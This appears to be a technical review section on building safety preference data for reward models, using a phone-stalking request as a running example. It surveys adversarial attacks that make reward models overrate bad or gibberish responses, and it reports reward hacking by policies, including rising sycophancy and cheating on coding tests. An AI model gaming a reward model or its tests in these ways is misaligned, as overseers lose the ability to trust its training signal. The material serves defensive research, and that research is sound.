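In this example, a user asks how to secretly track an ex-partner's phone. A good response declines, explains that secret tracking is a form of stalking and usually illegal, and offers help with a possible underlying problem, such as a custody dispute. The developer uses this as the chosen response and has four candidates for the rejected one. The reward gaps below are invented, and the last column is calculated from them with the Bradley–Terry model.

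| Rejected response | Content | Reward gap | Labelers prefer the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude guide | Working instructions, full of insults and misspellings | 8 | 99.97% |
| Polished guide | A word of caution, then the same instructions in calm, clear prose | 7 | 99.9% |
| Leaky refusal | A polite refusal that names a suitable app and the setting that hides it | 3 | 95% |
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that." | 1 | 73% |

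The crude guide is the worst of the four responses, but it differs from the chosen response in several ways at once. As in the earlier comparisons of blunt recipes with polite refusals, a reward model could learn to penalize only the tone and score the polished guide as high as the chosen response. Comparing the polished guide with the chosen response teaches the model to penalize the instructions themselves, which also protects against crude guides.

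The leaky refusal matches the chosen response in tone and opening words, so it can teach a reward model that a refusal is bad if it gives away the answer. But it needs careful labelers. If 30% of them miss the leak and pick at random, the chosen response wins only 82% of comparisons, and the fitted reward gap falls from 3 points to 1.5.

The bare refusal teaches the reward model to prefer refusals that offer something useful, which helps prevent the over-refusal described earlier. It provides no evidence about harm, because neither response contains instructions.

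### Shortcuts in authorship, length and style

In real datasets, good and bad responses often come from different sources. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) work out what a reward model learns from such data. They trained reward models to score image captions without human preference labels, using human-written captions as the chosen responses and automatically generated ones as the rejected responses. Under idealized conditions, where the two sources are independent and the reward model can represent any score, the best-fitting score is, apart from scale, the logarithm of the ratio of a response's frequency among the chosen responses to its frequency among the rejected ones. Pukdee and colleagues found the same log ratio for synthetic comparisons. Anything that makes a response more common among the chosen responses raises its score, even if it has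 nothing to do with quality. If 80% of the chosen refusals but only 20% of the rejected harmful guides are under 50 words, length alone can add 1.4 points to a short response and take 1.4 from a long one.

Matching the average length of chosen and rejected replies doesn't necessarily solve this. Li and colleagues give a numerical example that carries over to safety data. Suppose half the replies are about drugs and half about weapons. Among the chosen replies, 80% of the drug replies are short and 80% of the weapons replies are long, while the rejected replies have the opposite pattern. Half of the chosen replies and half of the rejected replies are short, so comparing average lengths wouldn't reveal a problem. But the reward model can still learn to score short drug replies 2.8 points above long ones, and the reverse for weapons.

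One experiment paired each human caption with one that a model had written for the same image, and always labeled the human caption as better. The resulting reward model learned to recognize human writing, which doesn't help when a model wrote all the captions being compared. It agreed with the labels on a standard benchmark only 36% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. When used to pick the best of 16 captions, it did worse than random choice in all four tests. In one of them, 42.2% of its picks mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 37.0% of random picks.

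Their main method avoids the problem by changing a fact in the chosen caption to create the rejected one. If the original describes "two brown horses beside a red fence", the edited copy changes "red" to "blue". The author, length and style stay the same. Making the rejected caption more obviously wrong didn't help. When Li and colleagues changed every color, number and spatial word they could (nearly 14 per caption on average), the reward model got 99.6% of held-out pairs of that kind right, up from 82% with a single change. Its scores on two outside benchmarks hardly changed. Using the caption of a different image as the rejected response was even worse. The reward model got 99% of those pairs right but scored slightly lower on an outside benchmark than a model with no reward training.

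A developer could make a leaky refusal for the tracking request in the same way, by adding one sentence to a good refusal. But a planted error may not resemble the errors a policy makes. Every scorer in one of the captioning tests ranked a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time, yet the reward models trained on edited captions couldn't pick out the most truthful of 16 captions that a model had written.

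Holding a feature such as length constant within each pair doesn't teach a reward model to ignore it. The feature cancels out, as in the earlier example of recipes and politeness, so the weight on length depends on the other comparisons in training. In about two-thirds of the edited pairs, the two captions had the same length, but training also compared each caption with edited captions of other images. On the safety and bias part of one benchmark, a reward model built on a 2-billion-parameter network scored 99.8%, and one built on an 8-billion-parameter network by the same method scored 18.7%. Li and colleagues attribute both scores to length, because the smaller network tended to favor short responses and the larger one long responses, so neither score is good evidence about safety. To teach a reward model to ignore length, a developer needs pairs in which the better response is sometimes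 longer and sometimes shorter.

Another way to remove the advantage of polish is to make the bad response the more polished one. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report on Nvidia's reasoning models, took good responses from a weaker language model and bad ones from a stronger one. They had a model rewrite each prompt so that it strayed slightly from the original topic, then used the stronger model's answer to the rewritten prompt as the rejected response to the original. Such an answer is fluent and competent but addresses the wrong question. Asking strong models directly for subtly wrong answers didn't work.

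Judging by the log ratio, a reward model can learn to penalize the stronger model's style if that model writes only rejected responses. That risk was probably lower here because the models were two versions of DeepSeek-V3, which may well write alike, and because more than half of the 82,000 comparisons came from datasets labeled by people. Wang and colleagues also trained reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that the smaller ones were influenced more by style and less by overall quality. The largest scored 95.2% on RewardBench and the smallest 92.0%, but these results are for the whole mixture, so they don't isolate the effect of the off-topic answers.

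A developer could adapt the method to the tracking request by having a strong model write the polished guide and a weaker one write the refusal. It would be safer to have both models write both kinds of response, so that knowing which model wrote a response doesn't help predict which response is better.

### Why mediocre responses help

A dataset made up only of excellent refusals and harmful guides has nothing in between. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* argues that this makes the boundary between acceptable and harmful responses harder to learn.

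The paper analyzes a common way of building comparisons. A model generates $N$ responses to a prompt, a labeler picks the best as the chosen response, and the rejected response is either a random one of the others or the worst. The mathematics is simplest if the rejected response is instead a fresh draw from the same model, a case that the random version approaches as $N$ grows. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the model's responses that are no better than $y$. The best of $N$ responses is no better than $y$ only if all $N$ are, which has probability $F(y)^N$. When each individual response is rare, the ratio of its frequency among the chosen to its frequency among the rejected is therefore about $N\,F(y)^{N-1}$. The learned reward is the logarithm of that ratio, so the gap between a better response $y$ and a worse one $y'$ is approximately

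$$(N-1)\,\ln\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}.$$

The labeler always picks the best response, so the labels record only how responses rank. The learned reward gap between two responses therefore depends on how many of the model's responses rank between them, not on the size of the true gap.

Suppose that 10% of a model's responses to the tracking request are harmful guides and 90% are good refusals, with $N=4$. About 10% of responses are no better than the least harmful guide, and about 10% are no better than the worst refusal, so the learned gap between these two is close to zero, even though one is dangerous and the other isn't. A small estimation error could then reverse their order. Now suppose that 10% are harmful guides, 40% are mediocre responses such as bare refusals and vague lectures, and 50% are good refusals. The gap between the least harmful guide and the worst of the good refusals becomes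 $3\ln 5$, or about 4.8 points. For safety, the paper therefore recommends a source that gives many responses that are flawed without being obviously dangerous. The source still has to include harmful responses, because the aim is to widen the gap between them and acceptable ones.

The experiment behind this advice used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and only 512 comparisons per reward model, with $N=4$ and a random rejected response. Before building the comparisons, the researchers scored the generated responses and made those in a chosen score band more or less common. This could raise the share of the lowest-scoring 30%, for example, to about 68%. Over ten random seeds, making the lowest-scoring responses more common gave the clearest improvement in accuracy. Making them rarer lowered accuracy, and making the highest-scoring 30% more common lowered it substantially.

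The paper treats the low-scoring responses as mediocre, but they were selected only by score, so the lowest 30% would also include any harmful ones. Accuracy may have risen because the data contained more harmful responses, more mediocre ones, or both. The experiment is good evidence against using a pool of mostly excellent responses, but weaker evidence for including mediocre ones in particular. A more direct test would keep the number of harmful responses fixed and vary only the number of mediocre ones.

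How the developer picks the rejected response also changes how many pairs are mixed, with one harmful response and one harmless one. If 10% of responses are harmful, as in the earlier calculation, 18% of ordinary pairs are mixed. Pairing the best of four responses with a random one of the other three lowers that to 13%, while pairing it with the worst raises it to 34%. The paper's tests on general chat data loosely fit this pattern. Using the worst response worked better when there were few comparisons, and the two methods performed about equally when there were many.

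When labels are scarce, a larger $N$ can make each one more useful. On the same chat data, 2,048 comparisons that used the best of 16 responses gave the same accuracy as 8,192 ordinary pairs, although they required generating twice as many responses. With abundant data, the advantage can reverse. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, ordinary pairs beat best-of-eight pairs by up to 10 percentage points because the larger $N$ left too few comparisons among middling responses.

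### Two safe responses, or two unsafe ones

Most of PKU-SafeRLHF consists of comparisons between two safe or two unsafe responses. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* reports that including these pairs made its safety reward model perform worse on the researchers' own test set. The researchers read through the pairs and found that the two responses often differed little in safety, so they kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. They combined these with 42,393 comparisons from Anthropic's harmlessness data and 20,034 new ones labeled by a language model. The resulting reward model matched 72.5% of the labels in Anthropic's harmlessness test, not far below the 74.7% for Meta's safety reward model, which was trained on about a million comparisons.

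The decline could plausibly come from how training weights comparisons. Each comparison updates the reward model in proportion to the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong order. A mixed pair that the model already ranks correctly by 4 points has a weight of 1.8%, while a pair it scores as a tie has a weight of 50%, 28 times as much. In PKU-SafeRLHF, same-class pairs also outnumber mixed ones by about five to one. If labelers choose between two similar responses at random, the updates mostly cancel and leave only noise, but if they slightly favor the longer or more polite one, the updates add up and the reward model learns that preference. This effect should be limited, because a mixed pair regains its weight as soon as the model begins to rank it wrongly.

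The opposing argument is that a reward model needs these pairs to learn degrees of harm and of helpfulness. Mixed pairs might teach it that the polished guide and the leaky refusal are both worse than the chosen response, but not that the guide is much worse than the refusal. This matters in training methods like the one in *Nemotron-Cascade*, which compares each reply's reward with the average for a group of replies to the same prompt. If every reply in the group is harmful and all get the same score, training doesn't move the policy toward the less harmful ones.

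Unsafe–unsafe pairs can also make the main boundary more precise, because a large gap is easier to measure using responses of intermediate quality. Estimating the 7-point gap between the chosen response and the polished guide with a standard error of 1 takes about 1,100 direct comparisons. It takes only about 160 if half compare the chosen response with the leaky refusal and half compare the leaky refusal with the guide. The red-teaming researchers left out pairs of the second kind. Dai and colleagues' finding that harmlessness rankings worked better than a plain safety classifier also supports keeping such pairs.

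The red-teaming result is too weak to settle the question. It comes from preliminary experiments for which the paper gives no figures, and a test set that only pairs safe responses with unsafe ones wouldn't measure how well a model ranks two unsafe responses. Guan and colleagues found that mixed pairs worked much better alone than within the full dataset, which supports the same conclusion, but they trained policies directly, so their experiment is weaker evidence about reward models.

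The red-teaming researchers' explanation is about how far apart two responses are, and responses in the same class can still be far apart. The leaky refusal and the polished guide are both unsafe, but a careful labeler could easily rank them. Two guides that recommend different apps would be hard to rank, and labels on them probably do more harm than good. So it seems better to filter out pairs that labelers can't tell apart than to remove every same-class pair. Wang and colleagues did something like this when they dropped human-labeled pairs whose responses had been rated about equally good.

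Close pairs may still be worth having when the labels are reliable. In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) built comparisons for judging how language models call software tools. They scored each call by how closely it matched a known correct one, so a call with one wrong argument could be reliably labeled worse than the correct call. They balanced the data across narrow and wide score differences, and choosing pairs at random instead lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 67.2%. But random choice also changed the mix of sources and made the tasks simpler, so close pairs may explain only part of the drop, or none of it.

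A filter can also be too strict. For the comparisons they labeled with a language model, the red-teaming researchers required the two responses to differ by at least 3 points on a five-point safety scale. If a good refusal scores 5 and one that leaks harmful information scores 3, that rule discards the comparison. It keeps comparisons between the good refusal and either guide if the guides score 1, although a reward model probably needs less training to recognize those guides as bad.

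## Can a search for the reward model's own mistakes fill the gaps?

Red-teaming searches for prompts that make a policy behave badly. Training a reward model on many of the resulting responses changes it little, because it already scores them well below a good refusal. A developer can instead keep the prompt fixed and search for bad responses that score above the refusal. Policy optimization also moves toward high scores, so the search finds some of the same responses that optimization would reach. Training on these mistakes changes the reward model more than training on pairs it already ranks correctly.

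Reward models still make many mistakes that a search could find. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that leading reward models score some nonsense above good reference answers.

A search for high scores also returns responses that deserve them, so the developer has to work out which scores are wrong. Having people judge every candidate would be slow, so researchers have tried several substitutes.

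### Responses whose quality is known in advance

In *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) infer a response's quality from which policy wrote it. Their method, REFORM, starts with two policies, one that follows the preference dataset's labels and one that follows the reversed labels. The first should write mostly good responses and the second mostly bad ones, regardless of how the reward model scores them.

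REFORM then builds responses one token at a time. To find a bad response with a high score, it takes the five most likely next tokens from the reversed policy, uses the reward model to score the unfinished text with each one added, and picks a token that raises the score while keeping the text fairly fluent. To find a good response with a low score, it uses the ordinary policy and favors low scores. A new response counts as a mistake if it is bad but outscores the original chosen response, or if it is good but scores below the original rejected response. Pathmanathan and Huang add these mistakes to the dataset with the preference order corrected and retrain the reward model from scratch.

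One prompt asks how to launch a cyberattack on a financial institution. Both original responses explained how, and scored 3.3 and 2.1. The search found a refusal, full of misspellings and stray capitals, that scored −1.2. Ranking the refusal above the original rejected response creates a mixed comparison, between a refusal and a harmful answer, which the original pair did not provide. Another search was less useful. For a request about stealing personal data, it found a misspelled answer that scored 6.0, while the original chosen response scored 3.4. Both recommended phishing, so correcting their order teaches the reward model more about spelling than about harm.

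The researchers applied the search to the 5% of pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently in each of two safety datasets, which had 42,537 and 75,077 training pairs. To test robustness, they altered the better response in each test pair. The retrained models lost less accuracy when the changes added needless length, repetition or misspellings, but slightly more when they added capital letters. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on the smaller dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the larger one, but with 512 test pairs each, these drops could be due to chance. Retraining on all the data was essential, because fine-tuning the existing reward model on only the new pairs cut accuracy on the larger dataset to 51.5%, close to guessing.

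Gemini then rated how harmful the trained policies' replies were. The policies that used the repaired reward did as well as the others or slightly better with best-of-16 sampling, reinforcement learning and DPO. None of these tests involved much optimization, since best-of-16 sampling can't move far from the reference policy and the reinforcement learning runs stopped early. The robustness test altered only good responses, so it doesn't measure how often bad ones still score too high.

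### A second reward model as the check

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use disagreement between two reward models instead. They train a policy to write responses that the reward model under attack, $R_1$, scores above its average for that prompt, and that a second reward model, $R_2$, scores very low. Above that threshold, the policy's reward is

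$$R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y),$$

with $\lambda$ around 10. Ordinary responses average 0 on both scales, with a standard deviation of 1. If $\lambda=10$, a response that scores 1 with the first model and −2 with the second earns 21, while one that scores 1 with both earns −9. The researchers keep responses with unusually large disagreement and use them as rejected responses, each paired with an ordinary response that the first model scores above average.

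The search worked on three leading reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. In 100%, 83% and 79% of cases respectively, human judges agreed that the response it found was worse than the one it was paired with. One reward model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, and another to text without punctuation.

An ordinary optimizer might seldom reach such responses. In a test with a gold reward model, a response was a failure if the attacked model scored it above average but the gold model scored it among the very worst. The adversarial policy produced a failure for 93% of training prompts. A policy trained on the ordinary reward for three times the best number of steps produced one for 3%, and it often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

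Repairing the extreme failures still helped with ordinary training. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the original data, retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, but fell from 85.4% to 85.1% on the safety part. In the gold-model test, the policy's true reward peaked only slightly higher but fell much less afterward. With human preference data, and with Llama 405B and DeepSeek-R1 as judges, policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps.

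Policies did worse when the researchers added many more than 1,000 repair pairs. The researchers attribute this to a lack of variety in the adversarial responses. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

### Edits that shouldn't improve a response

Some changes to a response shouldn't raise its score. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) apply this idea to reward models and search-ranking models. They keep editing a rejected response, for example by swapping letters or words, until it outscores the chosen one. They also insert an unrelated sentence into a chosen response and count any increase in its score as a mistake.

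During training, the method alters the responses in each batch and penalizes the reward model whenever an altered copy outscores its original. A combined version also makes small changes to the numbers that represent each token inside the model. Neither version needs new labels. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against a 3-billion-parameter reward model, with up to 512 rounds of edits per response.

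| Trained against | Letter and word edits | Gradient-guided token swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Letter and word edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Combined method | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

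The combined method also roughly tripled the average number of edits that successful attacks of the first two kinds needed. Plausible word swaps, which a language model generates, still nearly always succeeded. Ordinary accuracy fell only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%.

The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with each kind of reward model and used Gemini 3 Flash to compare the policies' answers. It preferred the policy trained on the repaired reward 46.1% to 39.9%, and the rest were ties. Halving the KL penalty narrowed the lead to 46.3% against 42.6%, although robustness should matter more when the policy is freer to move away from the reference policy. The policies trained on the repaired reward also stayed closer to the reference policy. The improvements in general answer quality are real but modest, and the comparison didn't measure rare harmful replies.

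### When the automatic label is wrong

REFORM's labels can be wrong because steering a good policy toward low scores may make its responses worse. The garbled refusal to help with a cyberattack is still better than instructions for one, but a garbled answer to a harmless question may deserve its low score. The labels also depend on the dataset's standard of good behavior, and the dataset can have a phishing guide as the chosen response. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini to check whether the new responses belonged to the intended class, but trained on them without further human labeling.

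Disagreement between the two reward models misses mistakes that both make, as in the earlier example of five models that all overrated disguised bomb-making instructions. The second model can also be wrong. If it gives a low score to an unfamiliar but excellent partial answer, the method labels that answer as rejected, and the repair teaches the reward model to avoid it. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement had almost no correlation with gold scores on ordinary responses (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation on the adversarial responses (−0.70), so it is a reasonable warning sign only when it is extreme.

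Even random edits can improve a response. Deleting the app's name from the leaky refusal to the phone-tracking request would make the refusal safer, and scrambling a working procedure may make it less dangerous. The larger limitation is that this test only damages existing text, so it can't produce a fluent harmful answer of a new kind, which is what worries developers most.

Mistaken labels limit the gap a reward model can learn between an exploit and a good response, as they do with human labelers. If a fifth of these comparisons are backward, the gap is only about 1.4 points.

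Using a language model to check the labels helps only if the exploits don't also work on it. Bukharin and colleagues had Llama 405B judge attacks on the 70-billion-parameter reward model. It confirmed 24% of them, while people confirmed 83%. The same weakness could affect the judges that compare trained policies.

### Does repair remove the error or move it?

Suppose a reward model overrates ten unrelated bad behaviors by 5 points each, and the reference policy shows each of them once in a million replies. If all other replies score 0 and $\beta=0.3$, the exponential formula makes 99.4% of the optimized policy's replies bad. Completely repairing nine of the ten errors lowers the share only to 95%, because the optimized policy shifts to the remaining bad behavior. If all ten errors instead depend on the same feature, one repair can fix them all.

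Baldo and colleagues seem to have faced the first situation, since the policy exploited their retrained reward model mostly in new ways. This is consistent with the finding that an attack stopped working after two rounds of repair, because that finding shows only that one search method no longer succeeded. The policies in that study also lasted longer before getting worse, as we would expect if repair removes the easiest exploits first.

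Other results suggest that different reward model faults share some features. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a policy to exploit a reward model on coding tasks only. Its rate of sycophancy (abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees) rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Defenses transferred less evenly. A detector trained on sycophancy cut the length of padded answers from 347 to 178 tokens, but reduced cheating on coding tests only from 61.3% to 48.2%. So a repair may protect against related faults, but a developer can't assume that it covers a different kind of task.

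### Repair without retraining the reward model

HARVE, a method that Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) present in *HARVE*, changes only the reward model's last layer. That layer is the weighted sum of features described earlier, written here as $r=w^\top h$, with features $h$ and weights $w$. HARVE takes pairs in which the reward model wrongly scores a flawed response above a good one, and averages the difference in $h$ for each kind of flaw. It then changes the weights to

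$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha Pw,$$

where $P$ projects onto the space spanned by those average differences. For any direction $v$ in that space, the new weight is $(1-\alpha)\,w^\top v$. With $\alpha=1$, moving in that direction no longer affects the score. The researchers chose values from 1.1 to 2.5, all of which reverse the effect. If a flaw used to add 1 point, it subtracts 0.25 points at $\alpha=1.25$ and 1.5 points at $\alpha=2.5$. A good response that shares the feature loses points too.

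The method needs only about 20 pairs for each of three or four kinds of flaw. Liu and colleagues tested eight reward models on RewardHackBench, a set of matched good and flawed responses. They report that average accuracy on the targeted flaws rose by 21.1 points and was 13.7 points higher than after fine-tuning. Their results for each model imply somewhat larger gains, of about 24 and 17 points. In those results, three of the eight models also became slightly less accurate on other kinds of flaw, although Liu and colleagues write that all eight improved.

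Fine-tuning barely changed some of the reward models, so it may have been a weak baseline. The study didn't compare HARVE with retraining from scratch, which worked much better than fine-tuning for REFORM. HARVE also requires someone to have already found and labeled the mistakes. Liu and colleagues didn't run the most important test, which is to train policies with the edited reward models.

Beigi and colleagues did run that test for another method that leaves the reward model unchanged. They train a detector on the reward model's internal features while an opposing policy learns to get high scores without being caught. The detector then reduces the reward for suspicious responses during ordinary policy training. These are their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

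| Training | Sycophancy | Cheating on coding tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Reward model repaired using disagreement | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the opposing policy's exploits | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Original reward model with detector | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Both forms of retraining prevented much of the damage, but the detector prevented more. Beigi and colleagues argue that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. But they also freeze the detector before the final policy training, so a long enough run might find responses that get past it too. The detector may have done better because it was trained against an opponent that kept changing. Baldo and colleagues kept updating their defense during the final run, using a language model to write new penalties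 as exploits appeared. Their counseling policy finished with a benchmark score of 3.80 instead of 3.37.

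## Can labeling during training supply the missing coverage?

A fixed dataset can't contain responses that the policy learns to write only after the data is collected. Developers can periodically pause training, sample responses from the current policy, and pay people to compare them. If the policy has begun to exploit a mistake in the reward model, the samples will probably include the exploit, and labelers can rate it lower. Bai and colleagues did this at Anthropic, as did Meta's Llama 2 team, and both collected new labels roughly every week.

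### The labeling loop

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a general version of this loop. In each round, the developer fits a reward model to all the comparisons collected so far and trains a policy against it. The developer then draws a batch of new prompts, samples one response per prompt from each of two policies, has labelers compare each pair, and adds the results to the dataset.

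One of the two policies is the best the developer has so far. The other is there only to make the comparisons informative, so it doesn't matter if its responses are bad. If the original dataset already covers both the reference policy and a good policy, Xiong and colleagues use the reference policy as the second policy. Otherwise they choose the policy that differs most from the best one in ways the data cover poorly, subject to a limit on KL divergence. They prove that this more exploratory version finds a near-optimal policy even if the original dataset has poor coverage or is empty.

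The guarantee is hard to use directly. The number of rounds grows slightly faster than the number of features, so the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B would need about 44,000 rounds. Also, no one can compute the exploratory policy exactly for a neural network. Developers instead use substitutes, such as a checkpoint from another point in training, a different sampling temperature, or the best of several sampled responses.

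Even a few rounds of labeling during training seem to help. Xiong and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on helpfulness prompts, using a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers. Ordinary DPO on 77,000 comparisons from the starting model reached a gold reward of 2.15. A second run reached 2.67 by starting with 25,000 of those comparisons and using the other 52,000 labels over three rounds, each time to compare the current policy with the reference policy.

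Much of that improvement may not have required new labels. In a third run, the researchers trained a reward model on the original 77,000 comparisons and used it to label responses from successive policies. That run reached 2.59, although GPT-4 preferred the run with fresh labels by a wider margin on prompts like those in training. Training on the policy's own responses therefore seems to help even when the reward model supplies the labels. But a reward model can't correct its own mistakes this way. If it overrates a bomb-making procedure, it will label the procedure as the better response in every round.

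The KL penalty should also keep measuring distance from the original reference policy. If each round uses the previous round's policy as the reference instead, the effects of the rewards add up, and three rounds at $\beta=1$ allow as much movement as one round at $\beta=1/3$. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million response that the reward model overrates by 5 points, the response's share would rise from 0.015% after one round to 77% after three if the new labels didn't correct the mistake.

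### Why one round helps the next

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why labeling in rounds can need far fewer labels than labeling one large batch. Their target is the best policy under the true reward and a KL penalty. Each round of labels moves the policy closer to this target, so its next responses are more like the target's and the next labels are more informative.

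The analysis assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features. Let $\ell_k$ be a bound on the error in the weights after $k$ rounds, measured in units of $\beta$, and let $n$ be the number of comparisons per round. Apart from logarithms,

$$\ell_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{A}{n}\,C(\ell_k), \qquad C(\ell)\le e^{2\ell},$$

where $C(\ell)$ measures how badly a policy at distance $\ell$ can cover the target and $A$ collects the other factors. Take the worst case for $C$, and set $A=1$ to keep the numbers small. If the initial error is 3 and each round has 100 comparisons, the bound falls to 2.0, 0.75, 0.21 and then 0.12. Spending all 400 comparisons on responses from the starting policy would only bring it down to 1.0.

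With 40 comparisons per round, however, the bound after the first round is 3.2, which is no better than the initial 3, so it never starts to shrink. The smallest useful batch in this example is about 45 comparisons for an initial error of 3 and about 4,500 for an initial error of 6. With a reward range of 5 and $\beta=0.3$, the initial error can be about 8.3. The worst-case coverage factor is then 17 million, as before, and the first batch needs about 250,000 comparisons. In the actual theorem, $A$ is much larger than 1, but $C$ may be far below its worst case if responses share features.

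On-policy labeling therefore still needs some initial coverage, but poor coverage increases the number of comparisons needed only at the start. Suppose the coverage factor is 10,000, the initial error is 5 and the developer wants an error of 0.1. Kim and colleagues show that, leaving out constants, a fixed dataset from the starting policy needs about a million comparisons, while on-policy labeling needs about 39,000. They also find that, if coverage improves fast enough, a developer can start with a large batch, make each of the next ones smaller, and finish with another large one for precision.

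These results concern coverage of the target policy, so if the target almost never gives harmful answers, later batches can cover it very well while containing almost no harmful answers. But the theorem guarantees accurate weights on every feature, including harmful ones, and the batch size this requires grows with $A$, which is inversely proportional to the smallest variance of any feature (or combination of features) in the target policy's responses. If one feature is 1 for a working bomb procedure and 0 otherwise, and the target gives such a procedure once in 10,000 replies, that variance is at most about 0.0001. This alone multiplies the required batch size by at least 10,000. If the target never gives such a procedure, the guarantee no longer applies to that feature's weight.

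Kim and colleagues also analyze a loop that avoids this problem. Half of each batch comes from the current policy, and the other half comes from a fixed distribution, chosen before training to cover the features of every possible response well. The required number of comparisons no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage or on how often the target gives harmful answers, and two rounds are enough. Computing the distribution would require searching all possible prompts and responses, which isn't feasible for text. But a developer could approximate the idea by reserving part of every batch for comparisons with harmful responses, whether or not the current policy still produces them.

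### Starting from someone else's reward model

A developer may be able to improve the initial coverage with an existing reward model, perhaps one trained for another language or a related task. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where a developer has several such models and doesn't know which is best. Each model implies a policy that could generate responses for labeling.

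They prove that a policy covers the best policy well if its own KL-penalized reward is nearly as high. Write $J_\beta$ for the average true reward minus the KL penalty, $\pi^*$ for the policy that maximizes it, and $R$ for the range of rewards. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]\le 1+\kappa_R\,\frac{J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\pi)}{\beta},$$

where $\kappa_R$ is roughly $e^{2R/\beta}$. So the developer can compare the candidate policies and take responses from the best one, without estimating coverage separately.

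The result depends on the KL penalty. Without it, a policy that always gives the second-best response could have almost the best possible reward and still never produce the best response. The penalty keeps such a policy from being close to optimal because it concentrates on one response.

The bound's usefulness depends on $\beta$. For a reward range of 1, $\beta=0.5$ and a shortfall of 0.05, the average density ratio is at most about 6.8. With a range of 5 and $\beta=0.3$, the same shortfall allows a ratio of about 50 trillion. Huang and colleagues therefore offer a sensible way to choose among reward models, but no strong guarantee for a lightly penalized policy. Their method also does little to supply bad responses, because it selects the best-behaved candidate. A policy it rejects might be a much better source of harmful answers.

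### When the policy stops misbehaving

As training succeeds, the policy produces fewer bad responses, so new comparisons contain less evidence about them. This is why Dai and colleagues had to start attacking their own model after the first round.

Suppose the reference policy gives harmful answers to 10% of the prompts in a safety set, and each round has 10,000 comparisons. The table gives the expected number of mixed comparisons, assuming the two responses are independent and every prompt is equally likely to get a harmful answer.

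| Harmful answers from current policy | Both responses from current policy | One response from reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 1% | 198 | 1,080 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 1,008 |

Comparing the current policy with the reference policy, as Xiong and colleagues did, keeps the supply of mixed comparisons fairly steady. This comparison doesn't help if the reference policy refuses nearly everything, or if the current policy has learned a new kind of harm that the reference policy doesn't produce.

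Labeling during training should correct thinning for faults that become common, such as padding or the "Okay" habit that Baldo and colleagues describe. If the reward model loses its penalty for such a fault, the policy will start to produce it, the next batch will contain it, and labelers will restore the penalty. This works less well for rare, severe harms, such as writing bomb-making procedures. Even a batch of 20,000 responses can miss a behavior that appears 1.5 times in 10,000. Also, if the developer trains the policy once more after the last round of labels, nobody labels what the final policy writes.

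How much a reward model forgets should depend on how the developer updates it. Retraining from scratch on only the newest comparisons would discard nearly all the evidence about harm. If a linear reward model has a separate weight for harm, further training on harmless pairs would, in theory, leave that weight unchanged, because the harm feature cancels out of every new comparison. But a neural network's features also change during training, so new comparisons that favor detail could raise the score of a detailed bomb-making procedure, and there might be no recent mixed pair to lower it again.

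The evidence on this is indirect. Pathmanathan and Huang had to retrain on old and new data together, because fine-tuning on the new pairs alone badly damaged a reward model's accuracy. Those new pairs were unusual, so ordinary on-policy comparisons might do less damage. Xiong and colleagues keep all earlier comparisons in the training data, and the Llama 2 team kept its original 1.5 million open-source comparisons throughout RLHF. Neither group tested how removing the old data would affect the scores of harmful responses. The algorithm that Kim and colleagues analyze, by contrast, fits each new policy to only the latest batch.

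Keeping old harmful comparisons costs little because the labels are already paid for, but it probably isn't enough. If a first round yields 1,800 mixed comparisons and ten later rounds yield 20 each, the full dataset has 2,000 of them, but their share has fallen from 18% to 1.8%. Guan and colleagues' experiments suggest that this share can matter as well as the number, so the developer may need to give old mixed comparisons more weight. Methods that favor comparisons the current policy would be likely to produce, such as the one by Ackermann and colleagues, instead give the least weight to behavior the policy has stopped showing. Old failures may also be cruder than new ones, so a reward model that still recognizes the old ones can miss the new ones.

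### Choosing the least covered comparison

Labeling every response from every round would be expensive, and most pairs would add little. Active collection means labeling only the pairs expected to improve the reward model most.

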